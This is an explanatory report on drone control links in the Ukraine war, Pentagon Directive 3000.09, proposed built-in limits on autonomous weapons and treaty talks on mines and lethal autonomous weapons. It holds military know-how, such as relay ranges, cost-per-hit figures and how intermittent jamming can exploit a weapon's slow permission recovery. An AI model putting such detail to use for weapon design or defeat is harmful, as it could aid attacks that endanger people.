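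Fiber-optic cable lowers a drone's cost per hit only if it raises the hit rate enough to offset the price of the cable. If a $350 radio drone hits 20 percent of the time, each hit costs $1,750. Adding 20 kilometers of fiber at $30 per kilometer raises the drone's price to $950, so it has to hit more than 54 percent of the time to cost less per hit. At the old price of $5 per kilometer, 26 percent was enough. If the radio drone hits 40 percent of the time, a fiber-optic drone at the new price costs more per hit even if it never misses. This comparison leaves out the value of hitting a target that jamming would otherwise protect, which may be why units still buy the cable.

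There is little public evidence on how often fiber-optic drones succeed. Ukrainska Pravda describes them as able to reach a target with near certainty, but the soldiers it interviewed complained of faulty batches. One crew made three or four supply runs under fire to deliver drones that turned out to be defective. A member of a Ukrainian drone unit told the defense news site TWZ that unskilled pilots lose many of the drones.

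### How many units use it?

Estimates of the share of fiber-optic drones differ widely:

| Date | Drones counted | Fiber-optic share |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Russian drones in one unit's area near Kharkiv | 20–30% |
| January 2026 | Drones along the whole front | At most 15% |
| April 2026 | Ukrainian drones / Russian drones | 32% / 24% |
| September 2026 | Drones used by Ukraine's National Guard | 70% |

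The first figure comes from a platoon commander quoted by United24 Media, and the second from Serhii Melnyk, an official at Ukraine's 69th center, in Ukrainska Pravda. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) gives the April figures. The last comes from Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026), which reports that the National Guard's share used to be about a fifth.

Deliveries support the low January estimate. Ukraine's procurement agency supplied 374,000 fiber-optic drones in 2025, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year's fiber-optic drone total to Front* (2026). The Australian Army Research Centre estimates that Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones of all types a month that year, or at least 2.4 million in total, so about 15 percent were fiber-optic. The agency delivered about 344,000 more in under four months of 2026, nearly three times the previous monthly rate. The National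 Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces, so its 70 percent figure doesn't contradict the lower ones.

Zhluktenko, however, said in May that soldiers were using fiber-optic drones less than before because of the price. He may have been describing units that buy their own. Raikov said the state directly supplied only about a third of the fiber-optic drones that units needed, and that the rest came through government-backed marketplaces, unit budgets or soldiers' own money.

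### Cut cables and closed factories

A soldier who finds the fiber can cut it with scissors, and the operator loses control at once. But the fiber is very thin and hard to find, and the drone may be only minutes from its target. Branches, passing vehicles and the drone's own propellers probably break more fibers than soldiers do. *Fiber Optic Drones* (Braszko, 2025), a U.S. Army lessons-learned paper, calls the drones a significant challenge for anti-drone defenses. Nets, guns and interceptor drones still work against them because they don't depend on breaking the link.

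The enemy can also look for the operator. A crew using fiber can work in radio silence, so radio direction-finders don't help. The cable leads back toward the launch site, but following one strand for 15 kilometers would be slow and dangerous, especially in fields already covered with old fiber. Watching for the crew from the air is easier, and the Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces hunt Ukrainian drone operators.

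Fiber-optic drones need a steady supply of fiber, a weakness that radio-controlled drones don't have. Ukrainian drones struck Russia's only optical fiber plant in 2025, and it has been shut since. The Insider's *Russian imports of optical fiber used to control drones jumped tenfold* cites an estimate that Russia used 60 million kilometers of fiber from China that year, about a tenth of world production. Most of that probably didn't go into drones. Russia built around two million FPV drones in 2025, and if a quarter of them carried 20 kilometers each, they would have used 10 million kilometers. Ukraine also buys most of its fiber from China, and both armies now compete for it with companies building AI data centers.

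A fiber-optic drone needs lost-link behavior in case its cable breaks. The safest setting is to crash or disarm. A commander who wants the attack to continue has to authorize it in advance, as with a radio drone.

### Relays in the air

A radio relay receives a signal and sends it on. Putting the relay on a drone, a crewed aircraft or a tethered balloon extends the link, because a higher antenna has a more distant horizon. The horizon is about √(2*Rh*) away from an antenna at height *h*, where *R* is the Earth's radius. Radio waves bend slightly around the Earth, so engineers treat *R* as a third larger. With heights in meters, the longest link between two antennas is then about 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometers.

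For an attack drone 1 meter above flat, open ground, the formula gives these limits:

| Antenna | Height (meters) | Maximum distance to the drone (kilometers) |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's mast | 4 | 12 |
| Tethered balloon | 300 | 75 |
| Relay drone | 1,000 | 134 |
| Relay drone | 3,000 | 230 |

Raising the relay also shortens the radio shadows behind trees. If the relay is 1,000 meters up and 5 kilometers away, the shadow of a row of 15-meter-tall trees ends about 75 meters behind them. A truck parked 200 meters behind the trees would be outside the shadow, and the operator could watch through the drone's camera until the drone reached the truck.

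A relay at 3,000 meters is within line of sight of enemy jammers up to about 230 kilometers away. It has to transmit, so the enemy can locate it and shoot it down, and every drone that depends on it then loses contact at once. A balloon powered from the ground can stay up for days, but it can't dodge a missile. Some units use a mothership, a larger drone that carries FPV drones toward the target and can relay their signals. Gosselin-Malo (2025) reports in *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* that uncrewed motherships are becoming more common.

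### Mesh networks and satellites

In a mesh network, each radio can pass data to several others, so the signal can take another path if one radio fails. Russia has used such networks to steer long-range drones over Kyiv. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes footage released on September 29 of a strike on a business center there. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president on defense technology, said that a jet-powered Geran-5 hit the building while a second jet drone circled at nearly 3 kilometers, filming and relaying the first drone's signal. The chain of radios began at ground stations near the front or along the borders of Russia and Belarus. The video got through even though Ukraine has jammers all over the city.

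A relay chain fails if any of its hops, the transfers from one radio to the next, fails. With five hops that each work 95 percent of the time, the chain works 77 percent of the time (0.95⁵). If each hop has two radios and either can reach the next pair, the figure rises to almost 99 percent. This calculation assumes independent failures, but one strong jammer or one destroyed ground station could disable both radios of a pair. Each hop can also add delay, and a drone flying at 500 kilometers per hour covers about 70 meters in half a second.

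A satellite terminal avoids the chain, and its upward-pointing antenna is harder for a ground jammer to disrupt. Oleksiy Babenko, a drone company director quoted by Militarnyi, said a Starlink terminal was also cheaper than fiber, at 18,000 hryvnias (about $420) compared with $700 for 35 kilometers of fiber. He said a pilot using Starlink could fly the drone from a café in Kyiv.

A satellite link depends on whoever runs the satellites. In early February 2026, SpaceX blocked the unauthorized Starlink terminals that Russian forces had been using, and Russia turned to mesh radios instead. A commander planning a satellite-controlled attack has to consider whether a company in another country might cut the connection during the flight.

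### Three missions

Fiber removes most of the need for autonomy in a strike on a truck 15 kilometers away, because the operator can watch the truck and call off the attack until just before impact. The remaining reasons to add autonomy are broken cables, the price of fiber and the shortage of pilots.

Keeping a link to the drone is harder on a deep strike. Even a 100-kilometer reel wouldn't reach Kyiv from most Russian launch sites, so the operator has to rely on relays or satellites. Either can fail after the drone has flown for hours, so someone has to decide before launch what the drone should do if that happens. If the target is a fuel depot, the drone can continue to the stored coordinates without software that selects targets. A missile launcher may have moved, so the drone would have to search for it without an operator or abandon the attack. For targets that can move, a better link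 makes autonomous attacks rarer, but someone still has to decide whether to allow them.

With a swarm, operators run out of attention before they lose the radio link. Suppose that ten drones arrive within two minutes and each final approach needs a minute of attention. One operator then has two minutes for ten minutes of work. Software could make the waiting drones circle, but if each has five minutes of battery left, the operator can complete only about five attacks. The commander must then accept the loss of the other five drones, let them attack without an operator, or bring in more operators. Ukraine's Typhoon unit, which trains National Guard pilots, needs at least three months to bring a new operator to a basic level.

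According to the Institute for the Study of War, a source in Russia's defense industry told the news agency TASS that pilots had tested AI in combat to switch among several FPV drones while the others flew on cruise control. That would demand less of a pilot's attention during the flight out, but not when several drones reach their targets at once. Fiber-optic control doesn't solve this problem either, because each drone in a swarm needs its own cable and the cables can tangle.

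CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* calls the tether to a human operator the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. Responsible Statecraft agrees, but concludes that drones are less threatening than their makers claim. Jack Schwencke (2026) argues for keeping the tether in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, a Real Clear Wire commentary that WorldNetDaily carried on September 20. He says the preference for a human on the loop "is more than a normative one". A tether does have practical advantages, since an operator with a working link can redirect a drone when its target has gone, avoid hitting the same vehicle twice and call off the attack if a ceasefire begins. These advantages justify paying for better links, but they don't help a commander whose link has already failed.

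### What operators do with the picture

A video link lets an operator spare civilians but doesn't ensure that the operator will. Russian FPV pilots in southern Ukraine have hit clearly civilian targets so often that the practice is known as a "human safari", according to the Institute for the Study of War. The pilots could see their victims on live video, and a United Nations inquiry concluded that these attacks amount to war crimes and crimes against humanity.

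Overloaded operators can cause unintended harm. In the swarm example, 12 seconds might be enough to confirm that a vehicle in an empty field is a tank, but probably not to notice that a truck in a village has stopped outside a clinic. If the operator just approves what the software suggests, the records will still show that a human authorized the attack. A commander can reduce this risk by giving each operator fewer drones or spacing out their arrivals, but both give the enemy more time to shoot the drones down.

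## The Pentagon's autonomy directive and proposals for built-in limits

When the link fails, or one operator has too many drones to watch, the only limits on a weapon are those people built into it or loaded before launch. The Department of Defense issued its main policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and replaced it with a longer version in January 2023. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the first version, compares the two line by line in *NOTEWORTHY*.

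### What the directive requires

The directive's best-known rule requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define that phrase. Just Security notes that U.S. diplomats called the wording deliberately vague in 2016, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The rule doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A commander who sets the box, target class and time window for the radar munition at 22:00 might satisfy it.

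The rule on time and place is more concrete. A weapon must complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. With the link jammed, the radar munition can't get that input, so it must stop after 04:00 or outside the square, even if it has found a good target.

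The directive sets no maximum for the area or the time period. An area 200 kilometers wide and a period of a week could meet this rule if the commander intended them. The weapon must stay within the commander's limits, but whether those limits are too loose depends on the law of war, the rules of engagement and the officials who review the weapon.

Testing has to be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. The Department of Defense counts jamming, decoys and lost communications among the causes of failure, so a weapon that attacks the wrong target because of jamming has failed under the directive. But minimizing failure means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The directive explicitly rejects the lowest possible risk as the standard, which a weapon could meet by never attacking. It gives no figure for an acceptable level.

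An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, along with the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. They check the design's limits on time and area, its risk to things that are not targets, and its legality.

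Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not apply at all to munitions that an operator guides manually by wire or laser, and it probably does not apply to a fiber-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact.

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Under the 2012 version, a waiver could not remove the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause omits that exception, but a separate section still requires a legal review of every such weapon. Congress has since required the secretary of defense to notify it of waivers, in a provision reproduced in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*.

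The radar munition would need both senior approvals, but the directive doesn't ban offensive weapons of this kind. According to Just Security, as of July 2026 there were no known reports that the United States had deployed one, and no known Pentagon statement that it hadn't.

### What changed in 2023

| Subject | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
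| If the weapon can't keep to them | Stop, or "seek" operator input | Stop, or "obtain" operator input |
| Purpose of testing and training | To "ensure" proper functioning | To "provide sufficient confidence" in it |
| Lost communications | A specific rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms | No separate rule |
| Modified autonomous weapons | No list of changes that require a new review | New review if algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures differ substantially |
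| Supervised defenses exempt from senior review | Those protecting crewed sites and platforms | Also networked defenses and those protecting uncrewed vehicles |

Breaking Defense reported that the directive had grown from 15 pages to 24 without adding major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Scharre gives more weight to the new limit on the area where a weapon can operate, which supplements the existing limit on time. He reads this as meaning that the Pentagon can't field weapons unbounded in time and geography.

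"Obtain" is also stricter than "seek" because it requires an answer. A munition that transmits a request into heavy jamming has sought input, and a careless programmer might let it continue after a minute of silence.

The Pentagon's 2012 directive prohibited an uncrewed system carrying semi-autonomous weapons from starting to choose its own targets when its link fails. The 2023 version dropped this rule, but much of the protection remains. A drone designed to choose targets after losing its link has an autonomous mode, and the 2023 version requires senior review of any weapon with such a mode. Officials could still approve the drone, as they could have approved an exception under the 2012 version.

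Scharre calls the rule on modified weapons particularly consequential. The maker of the Swedish drone software said it could update a recognition model within a day. If an update helped an American drone recognize the same tanks under new camouflage, the existing approval would probably cover it, but adding trucks to the permitted targets would probably require a new review. Before a weapon is fielded, officials have to verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct bad behavior, though engineers could also use fast updates to get around the review.

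The exemption for networked defenses matters most when communications fail. Under the old version of the directive, people were beside a supervised weapon and could shut it down by hand. The new version doesn't require anyone to be there. If jamming cuts the link to an unattended gun, nobody can stop it unless someone goes to it.

### The overdue rewrite

On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of 90 days, or September 3, and required a review every year after that. No new version had appeared publicly by early December, so the 2023 version is the latest one the public can examine. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or may have issued a new version without publishing it.

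Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) said in March that a January Pentagon memo on AI had "apparently removed" the requirement for human judgment. But that summer, Arms Control Today still described the requirement as established in the directive. The two accounts don't necessarily conflict, because a memo that pushes for faster adoption could weaken the rule in practice without repealing it.

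The new text will have to address lost links. The White House wants military AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. Nobody can monitor the radar munition once jamming starts. The Pentagon could accept software that monitors itself, or it could require a link. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defense bill of June 2026, which would write the review process into law, raises the same question. According to Arms Control Today, the bill would require operator supervision, ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. A strict reading of those requirements could rule out weapons designed to continue without a link.

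The Pentagon is organizing to use many more uncrewed weapons. A new four-star command for these weapons is supposed to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Golden Horde and the fallback aim point

Between December 2020 and May 2021, the U.S. Air Force tested bombs that checked preset rules in flight. In the program, called Golden Horde, small glide bombs used radios to share information and divide targets among themselves. Planners loaded the rules of engagement and target priorities beforehand. The Air Force Research Laboratory, which ran the program, said the bombs could select only from preset plays and could not break the rules.

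In the first test, an F-16 released two bombs over a range. The bombs made contact with each other and detected a device jamming satellite navigation. Their software checked the rules and identified two targets that ranked higher than the jammer. But the bombs had been loaded with incorrect software, so the new guidance commands never reached their navigation systems. Both bombs hit a fail-safe location that planners had set in advance.

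The rule check and the fallback both worked, and the fault was in the connection between the decision and the steering. A test of the targeting software alone could have missed it. The fallback was important because a glide bomb can't return to base or wait for instructions, so someone has to choose where it will come down. Choosing a spot is easy on a test range, but in a war the spot has to stay empty until the bomb arrives, and the bomb has to navigate well enough to reach it.

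The Air Force then tested larger groups of bombs in February and May 2021. The bombs needed a working radio network to cooperate. If an enemy jammed the network, each bomb would need its own target or fallback point, assigned before the flight, as the Brimstones fired in column mode did.

### Carey's map of permissions

Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposed a more general scheme in the Lieber Institute article of August 2026 cited earlier. Carey starts with "programs" that each specify a target class, rules for engaging it and a level of autonomy. Warship crews already choose among such programs for their Aegis air defenses. A small drone is harder to manage this way because it may fly over a village, a friendly platoon and empty enemy territory in one sortie, and changing its program in flight requires a radio link.

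Carey would therefore load a map of permissions before launch. Testers first certify how reliably each type of drone carries out each program. Staff then divide the battlefield into cells and rate the risk in each one, mainly by whether civilians or friendly troops are there. The commander sets a limit on autonomy in each cell for a set time. In flight, the drone checks its position and the time against the map and changes its program accordingly.

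Suppose a drone has a medium rating for attacking armored vehicles. It crosses a village 8 to 10 kilometers from its launch point and then reaches an empty field 4 kilometers square. The commander opens the field from 02:00 to 04:00 to any drone with at least a medium rating, but the village requires a high one.

| Place and time | What the drone may do | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Village | Attack only under direct human control | No attack |
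| Field, 02:00 to 04:00 | Select and attack armored vehicles | May continue |
| Field after 04:00 | Operate only in its most restrictive mode | No attack |

Carey writes that a drone should switch to its most restrictive mode when a time window expires or the drone crosses a boundary, and stay there until someone loads a new designation. Taken literally, this would stop the drone from regaining permission when it leaves the village for the field. Carey probably means the boundary of the area covered by the drone's stored map, since elsewhere in the article drones change programs at each boundary without receiving a message.

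An attack under way at 04:00 needs its own rule. If the drone flies at 20 meters per second and detects a tank 400 meters away, it needs 20 seconds to reach the tank, so its software should not begin that attack after 03:59:40.

Navigation drift reduces the part of the field where the drone can leave its restrictive mode. Suppose the enemy is jamming satellite navigation and the drone's position error can reach 2 percent of the distance it has flown, as in the Bakhmut example. After 10 kilometers the error could be 200 meters, so the drone may still be over the village when its computer first estimates that it has reached the field. It should stay in the restrictive mode until its estimated position is at least 200 meters inside the field.

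The error keeps growing while the drone circles:

| Time in the field | Distance flown | Possible error | Usable part of the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 10 km | 200 m | 13.0 km² |
| 20 minutes | 34 km | 680 m | 7.0 km² |
| 50 minutes | 70 km | 1,400 m | 1.4 km² |
| 75 minutes | 100 km | 2,000 m | None |

A drone that arrives at 02:00 therefore loses its permission at 03:15, well before the window closes, unless it can correct its position, which it could do by matching its camera image to stored terrain. To allow for drift, Carey says a drone should not be certified to act autonomously in a cell if its position uncertainty exceeds the cell's tolerance. The target also has to be inside the field, as with the radar munition's box.

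None of this helps if the field's rating is wrong, or becomes wrong when a family drives into it at 02:30. Carey concedes that the main difficulty is making the ratings accurate and keeping them accurate as the battle moves.

Reviewing every cell could be a lot of work. A sector 50 kilometers by 20 contains 1,000 cells of 1 square kilometer. If each one needs a new decision every two hours, an officer who does nothing else has about seven seconds per cell. Carey objects to operators who approve targets in seconds, and an officer working at this speed would be doing much the same thing. Carey answers that commanders can choose cells large enough to review properly. But a larger cell might contain both the village and the field, and then the village's ceiling should apply to all of it.

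### Oktenli's slow recovery

Carey's drone changes its permissions at lines and times that people chose before launch, but jamming, smoke and decoys can occur unexpectedly. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, addressed these disruptions in an August 2026 article for the Modern War Institute about a weapon's "permission state", meaning the actions its software may take without fresh human input. Oktenli argues that a weapon should lose a permission as soon as the evidence for it degrades, and regain it only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, after independent confirmation, or after new approval from an operator.

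Engineers call this difference hysteresis. A thermostat with a single switching point at 20 degrees would turn the heating on and off constantly as the room hovered around 20. A better one turns it on at 19 and off at 21, so between those temperatures the heating stays as it was.

Suppose a drone may attack only while its software is at least 80 percent confident that the target is an armored vehicle. As smoke drifts past, readings taken one second apart are 84, 78, 83, 79 and 85 percent. With a single threshold, the drone would lose or regain permission to attack every second, which Oktenli calls "permission flapping". Under a stricter rule, it would lose permission at 78 percent and regain it only after 30 consecutive seconds above 90 percent. These numbers are invented, and Oktenli argues that each mission needs its own thresholds and waiting time. A short-range defense against a mass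 of missiles, for example, can't wait 30 seconds.

An enemy could exploit flapping. If one clear reading restores full permission, the enemy can influence when the weapon attacks by pausing the jamming just as the weapon turns toward a decoy.

Oktenli wants planners to list the evidence that each action needs before anyone fields the weapon. Navigating might need only a rough position, while attacking needs a precise position and a stable identification. The list need not include a working link. The radar order was written on the assumption that the link will fail, so losing the link would not cancel the attack, but losing track of the munition's position would.

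The restored permission should also apply only to the evidence it was based on. In the earlier example, if a different truck came out from behind the barn, it would start a new track, and the old permission would not carry over. The permission should likewise be tied to the software version. Checking the version might catch an incorrect load like the one in the first Golden Horde test, if the check covered every program on board.

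Finally, testers should attack the recovery rule. Besides measuring whether jamming causes errors in the recognition software, they would plot what the weapon is permitted to do at each moment of the jamming. Oktenli says Pentagon test procedures already call for electronic attack and degraded conditions, but don't make this permission state a standard measurement.

One objection is that an enemy who knows the rule will jam continuously to create an area safe from attack. Oktenli replies that the enemy is jamming anyway, and that a weapon which keeps full authority on bad evidence "simply converts uncertainty into permission". The weapon should lose only the permissions that depend on evidence that has failed. It could still navigate, keep tracking a target, relay data or move to a safer area, and it might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target that several independent sensors can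 confirm.

This reply is convincing where a mistaken attack would be worse than a missed one, as it usually is near civilians. But it doesn't remove the drawback, and slow recovery even makes the sanctuary easier to maintain. If a weapon needs 30 seconds without disruption before it can attack, a jammer that disrupts it for one second in every 30 can stop it from attacking indefinitely while transmitting only about 3 percent of the time. Oktenli himself notes that intermittent jamming can be cheaper than continuous jamming and harder to locate. The same pulses would leave a single-threshold weapon with permission to attack most of the time.

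Independent sensors reduce the problem because the enemy has to disrupt several at once. Engineers could also let the weapon regain permission when, say, 55 of the last 60 seconds were good. The one-second pulses would no longer block the weapon from regaining permission, but the enemy could also more easily get a few seconds of false evidence past the rule.

In an earlier article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli argued that a weapon should pause before a high-stakes action and abort if authorization doesn't arrive in time. The check would sit outside the AI model, so that an enemy who deceived the model could not bypass the check by doing so. A strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need fresh human approval and would not happen if the link were jammed. For a radar in an empty field, the approval given at 22:00 might be enough, depending on how the planners had rated the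 stakes.

Neither Carey nor Oktenli reports a test of the proposed scheme.

### Clock, position and recognition

Both proposals depend on what the weapon can measure for itself:

| Limit | What the weapon has to know | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| No attack after 04:00 | The time | A slow or wrongly set clock |
| No attack outside the box | Its own position and the target's | Drift, false satellite signals, poor range estimates |
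| Armored vehicles only | What the object is | Misidentification and decoys |
| No attack near civilians | Whether people are present | People whom the sensors miss |
| No attack on friendly or surrendering troops | Whose side they are on and what they are doing | Similar equipment, ambiguous behavior |

A clock is by far the most dependable. An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 millionths of its running time, or about 0.6 seconds over eight hours. Once set, it needs no outside signal, and an enemy can't easily interfere with it from a distance.

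Position is harder, but engineers can usually measure how fast the error grows and leave a margin, as in the field example. False satellite signals are more dangerous than jamming because the weapon may not detect them. One defense is to compare satellite readings with the weapon's motion sensors. If drift could explain a difference of only 200 meters but the satellite reading jumps by 2 kilometers, the software should reject the satellite position and stay in a restrictive mode.

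A staff can move a boundary 200 meters inward to allow for drift, but it can't add a similar margin for errors in target recognition. Raising the required confidence from 80 to 95 percent will make the software reject some tractors and some real tanks, but it may not exclude an unfamiliar tractor that the software identifies as a tank with 99 percent confidence. Test results predict performance only to the extent that the battlefield resembles the test.

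Some distinctions are impossible to make with any camera. In Just Security's example of a tank formation that scatters, the drones can't tell which tanks belonged to it if another unit nearby has the same model.

Time and position limits can make up for weak target recognition if they confine the drone to a place where a mistake would do little harm, like the desert strip in the Brimstone example. In the village, the residents' safety depends almost entirely on recognition, so a drone without a communications link should not attack there unless its recognition is very good.

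## Treaty limits on mines and autonomous weapons

The limits that Carey and Oktenli propose would protect people only where an armed force chose to adopt them. A treaty can bind many armed forces to the same limit, and since 1907 governments have used treaties to require some mines to stop working after a set time. Once laid, a mine needs no operator and explodes when a ship, vehicle or person sets it off. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) describes such mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons in its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026).

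### One hour at sea

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid mines that broke loose and kept sinking merchant and fishing boats after the fighting ended. Hague Convention VIII, signed in October 1907, therefore forbids navies to lay unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. Anchored mines may stay live but must become harmless as soon as they break loose, and torpedoes must become harmless if they miss.

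A designer could meet the one-hour rule with a plug that dissolves in seawater, so that the mine floods and sinks. The time limit also limits the area a mine can endanger. In a 2-knot current, a mine drifts 2 nautical miles (3.7 kilometers) in an hour, and a navy that knows the current can predict where the danger will be. Over 30 days, the same current could carry the mine 1,440 nautical miles.

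### Thirty days on land

Amended Protocol II, adopted in 1996, belongs to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. The protocol's strictest expiry rule covers anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance, because nobody can record exactly where each one lands. Every such mine needs two mechanisms:

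- **Self-destruction:** a timer blows the mine up. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days.
- **Self-deactivation:** a part that the mine needs, usually its battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one activated mine in a thousand may still work after 120 days.

If an army scatters 5,000 mines, the treaty allows up to 500 to remain live after 30 days and up to 5 after 120. If 10 percent of the self-destruct timers fail, and battery life is independent of those failures, no more than 1 percent of the batteries can last beyond 120 days (0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001). A mine with a broken timer stays live until its battery runs down, as every battery eventually does. A deactivated mine still contains explosive, so clearance teams have to treat it as dangerous.

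The standard is easier to test when a mine uses two mechanisms, a timer and a battery. To show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than one mine in a thousand still works after 120 days, engineers would have to test about 3,000 mines without a failure. If they can assume that the timer and battery fail independently, about 30 tests of the timer and 300 of the battery, all without a failure, would be enough.

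The radar munition in the hypothetical order has a similar pair of limits, with the 04:00 cutoff as its timer and its fuel supply as the backup. If the cutoff failed, the munition, which can fly for nine hours, would not run out of fuel until several hours after 04:00.

Most governments decided that expiry rules did not protect civilians well enough and banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997. The United States and Russia never joined the ban, but both are parties to the 1996 protocol, which sets binding numerical limits on a weapon that attacks without an operator. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the ban, but the 1996 limits still apply to them.

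### The expert group's text

In 2023 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The Dutch chair circulated a draft and kept revising it.

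The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated December 18, included limits much like those in the radar order. Under the draft, states should ensure that the people responsible can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". A separate clause would keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter" and restrict its use to "military objects". The draft gave no figures, and it used "should" for these measures rather than the stronger "must".

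Two other clauses are relevant when communications fail. The first counts a weapon as autonomous even if a person has set the parameters of its targets, so it would cover the radar munition. Under the second, states should ensure that they can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself. A munition beyond radio contact could satisfy the second clause with a timer that destroys or disables it.

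By July 2026 the draft no longer restricted the weapons to military objects. The ICRC objected to the removal in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) and asked the group to restore the restriction. The draft still contained a general list of limits on September 1. According to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), paragraph 36 called for restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of engagements. It also called for assurances that only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters.

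The group adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on September 4. Yu's *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (2026) cites anonymous sources who said that American and Russian diplomats had reworked the text intensively in the last 15 hours. They deleted wording that required the weapons to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. The list of limits may have changed then too. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations.

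The definition also changed. Paragraph 25 of the adopted report covers any "combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together". It must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", and so causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The December draft had required a "functionally integrated" combination, and the chair said the new wording meant much the same.

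EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) casts doubt on that. Under the old wording, a weather station that sent data to a missile battery would not have been part of the weapon, because the battery could fire without it. The new wording might cover a loose network in which one sensor finds a target, a computer elsewhere validates it, and whichever weapon is available attacks. People might not be able to tell in advance which parts belonged to the system.

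The effect of any limit on the number of engagements depends on whether a group of munitions counts as one system or several. Suppose a treaty allowed each system three attacks. If eight munitions count as eight systems, a commander may launch them all and expect up to eight strikes, one from each. If they share data and count as one system, the whole group is limited to three strikes, and that limit is hard to enforce once the munitions lose contact.

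### The Red Cross limits

In a position paper published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026, the ICRC argues that an attack begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody can make a legal assessment after that. The 1996 protocol treats laying a mine similarly. The person who activates the weapon must therefore ensure that every strike it might make would be lawful, anywhere in the area and at any time while it is active. The number of possible strikes grows with area and duration, so the ICRC wants a treaty to limit both.

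| Limit | December 2025 draft | ICRC proposal | Radar order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Military objects | Objects that are military by nature, and never people | Air-defense radars |
| Area | A defined perimeter | Limited, with no figure | 400 square kilometers |
| Duration | Limited, with no figure | Limited, with no figure | Two hours |
| Engagements | Limited, with no figure | Limited, with no figure | One |
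| Civilians | Reduce the likelihood of harm | Use only where civilians and civilian objects are absent | Nothing on board detects them |
| Ending the attack | Deactivation, self-destruction or both | Human intervention where feasible, otherwise self-destruction or neutralization | Permission ends at 04:00 |

Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature. A bus carrying soldiers is a military objective only because of its current use, and an hour later it may be full of schoolchildren. A weapon that has already been activated can't account for that change, so the ICRC would exclude targets that are military only by use. The radar order meets this restriction because its target is military by nature.

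It would probably fail the test for civilians. A farmhouse is a civilian object, and few land areas of 400 square kilometers are without one. A strict reading of the ICRC's rule would confine autonomous weapons to open sea, desert, ground that troops have fenced off, and perhaps the emptiest parts of a front line. The ICRC replies that most armed forces already use such weapons only where civilians are absent, and almost always with a person supervising. That describes ships' defensive guns fairly well, but Harpy much less well.

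The proposed ban on targeting people would cover any weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", wording that closely follows the 1997 mine ban. It would not protect a radar's crew from a weapon triggered by the radar itself. The ICRC thinks the ban would work best if states agreed on it before anyone developed such weapons, but they already exist if the account of the drones near Bakhmut is true.

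The ICRC also warns that a self-deactivation device doesn't by itself satisfy the duty to take precautions. If a commander could feasibly use another weapon that a person can stop, and doing so would reduce harm to civilians, the law may require that choice. On a front with heavy jamming, that weapon may not be available.

The ICRC's position helps users of Harpy on one point. When several munitions attack radars as part of a larger assault on an air-defense system, a commander may judge the military advantage of each strike in light of the whole assault. Striking a radar of little value by itself could then justify more risk to civilians.

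### Is existing law enough?

Jurist, a legal news site, reports that the United States prefers voluntary norms to immediate treaty prohibitions. Russia argues that the law of war already governs autonomous weapons and that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defense interests. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most governments at the conference agreed with them that existing law was not designed for automated targeting.

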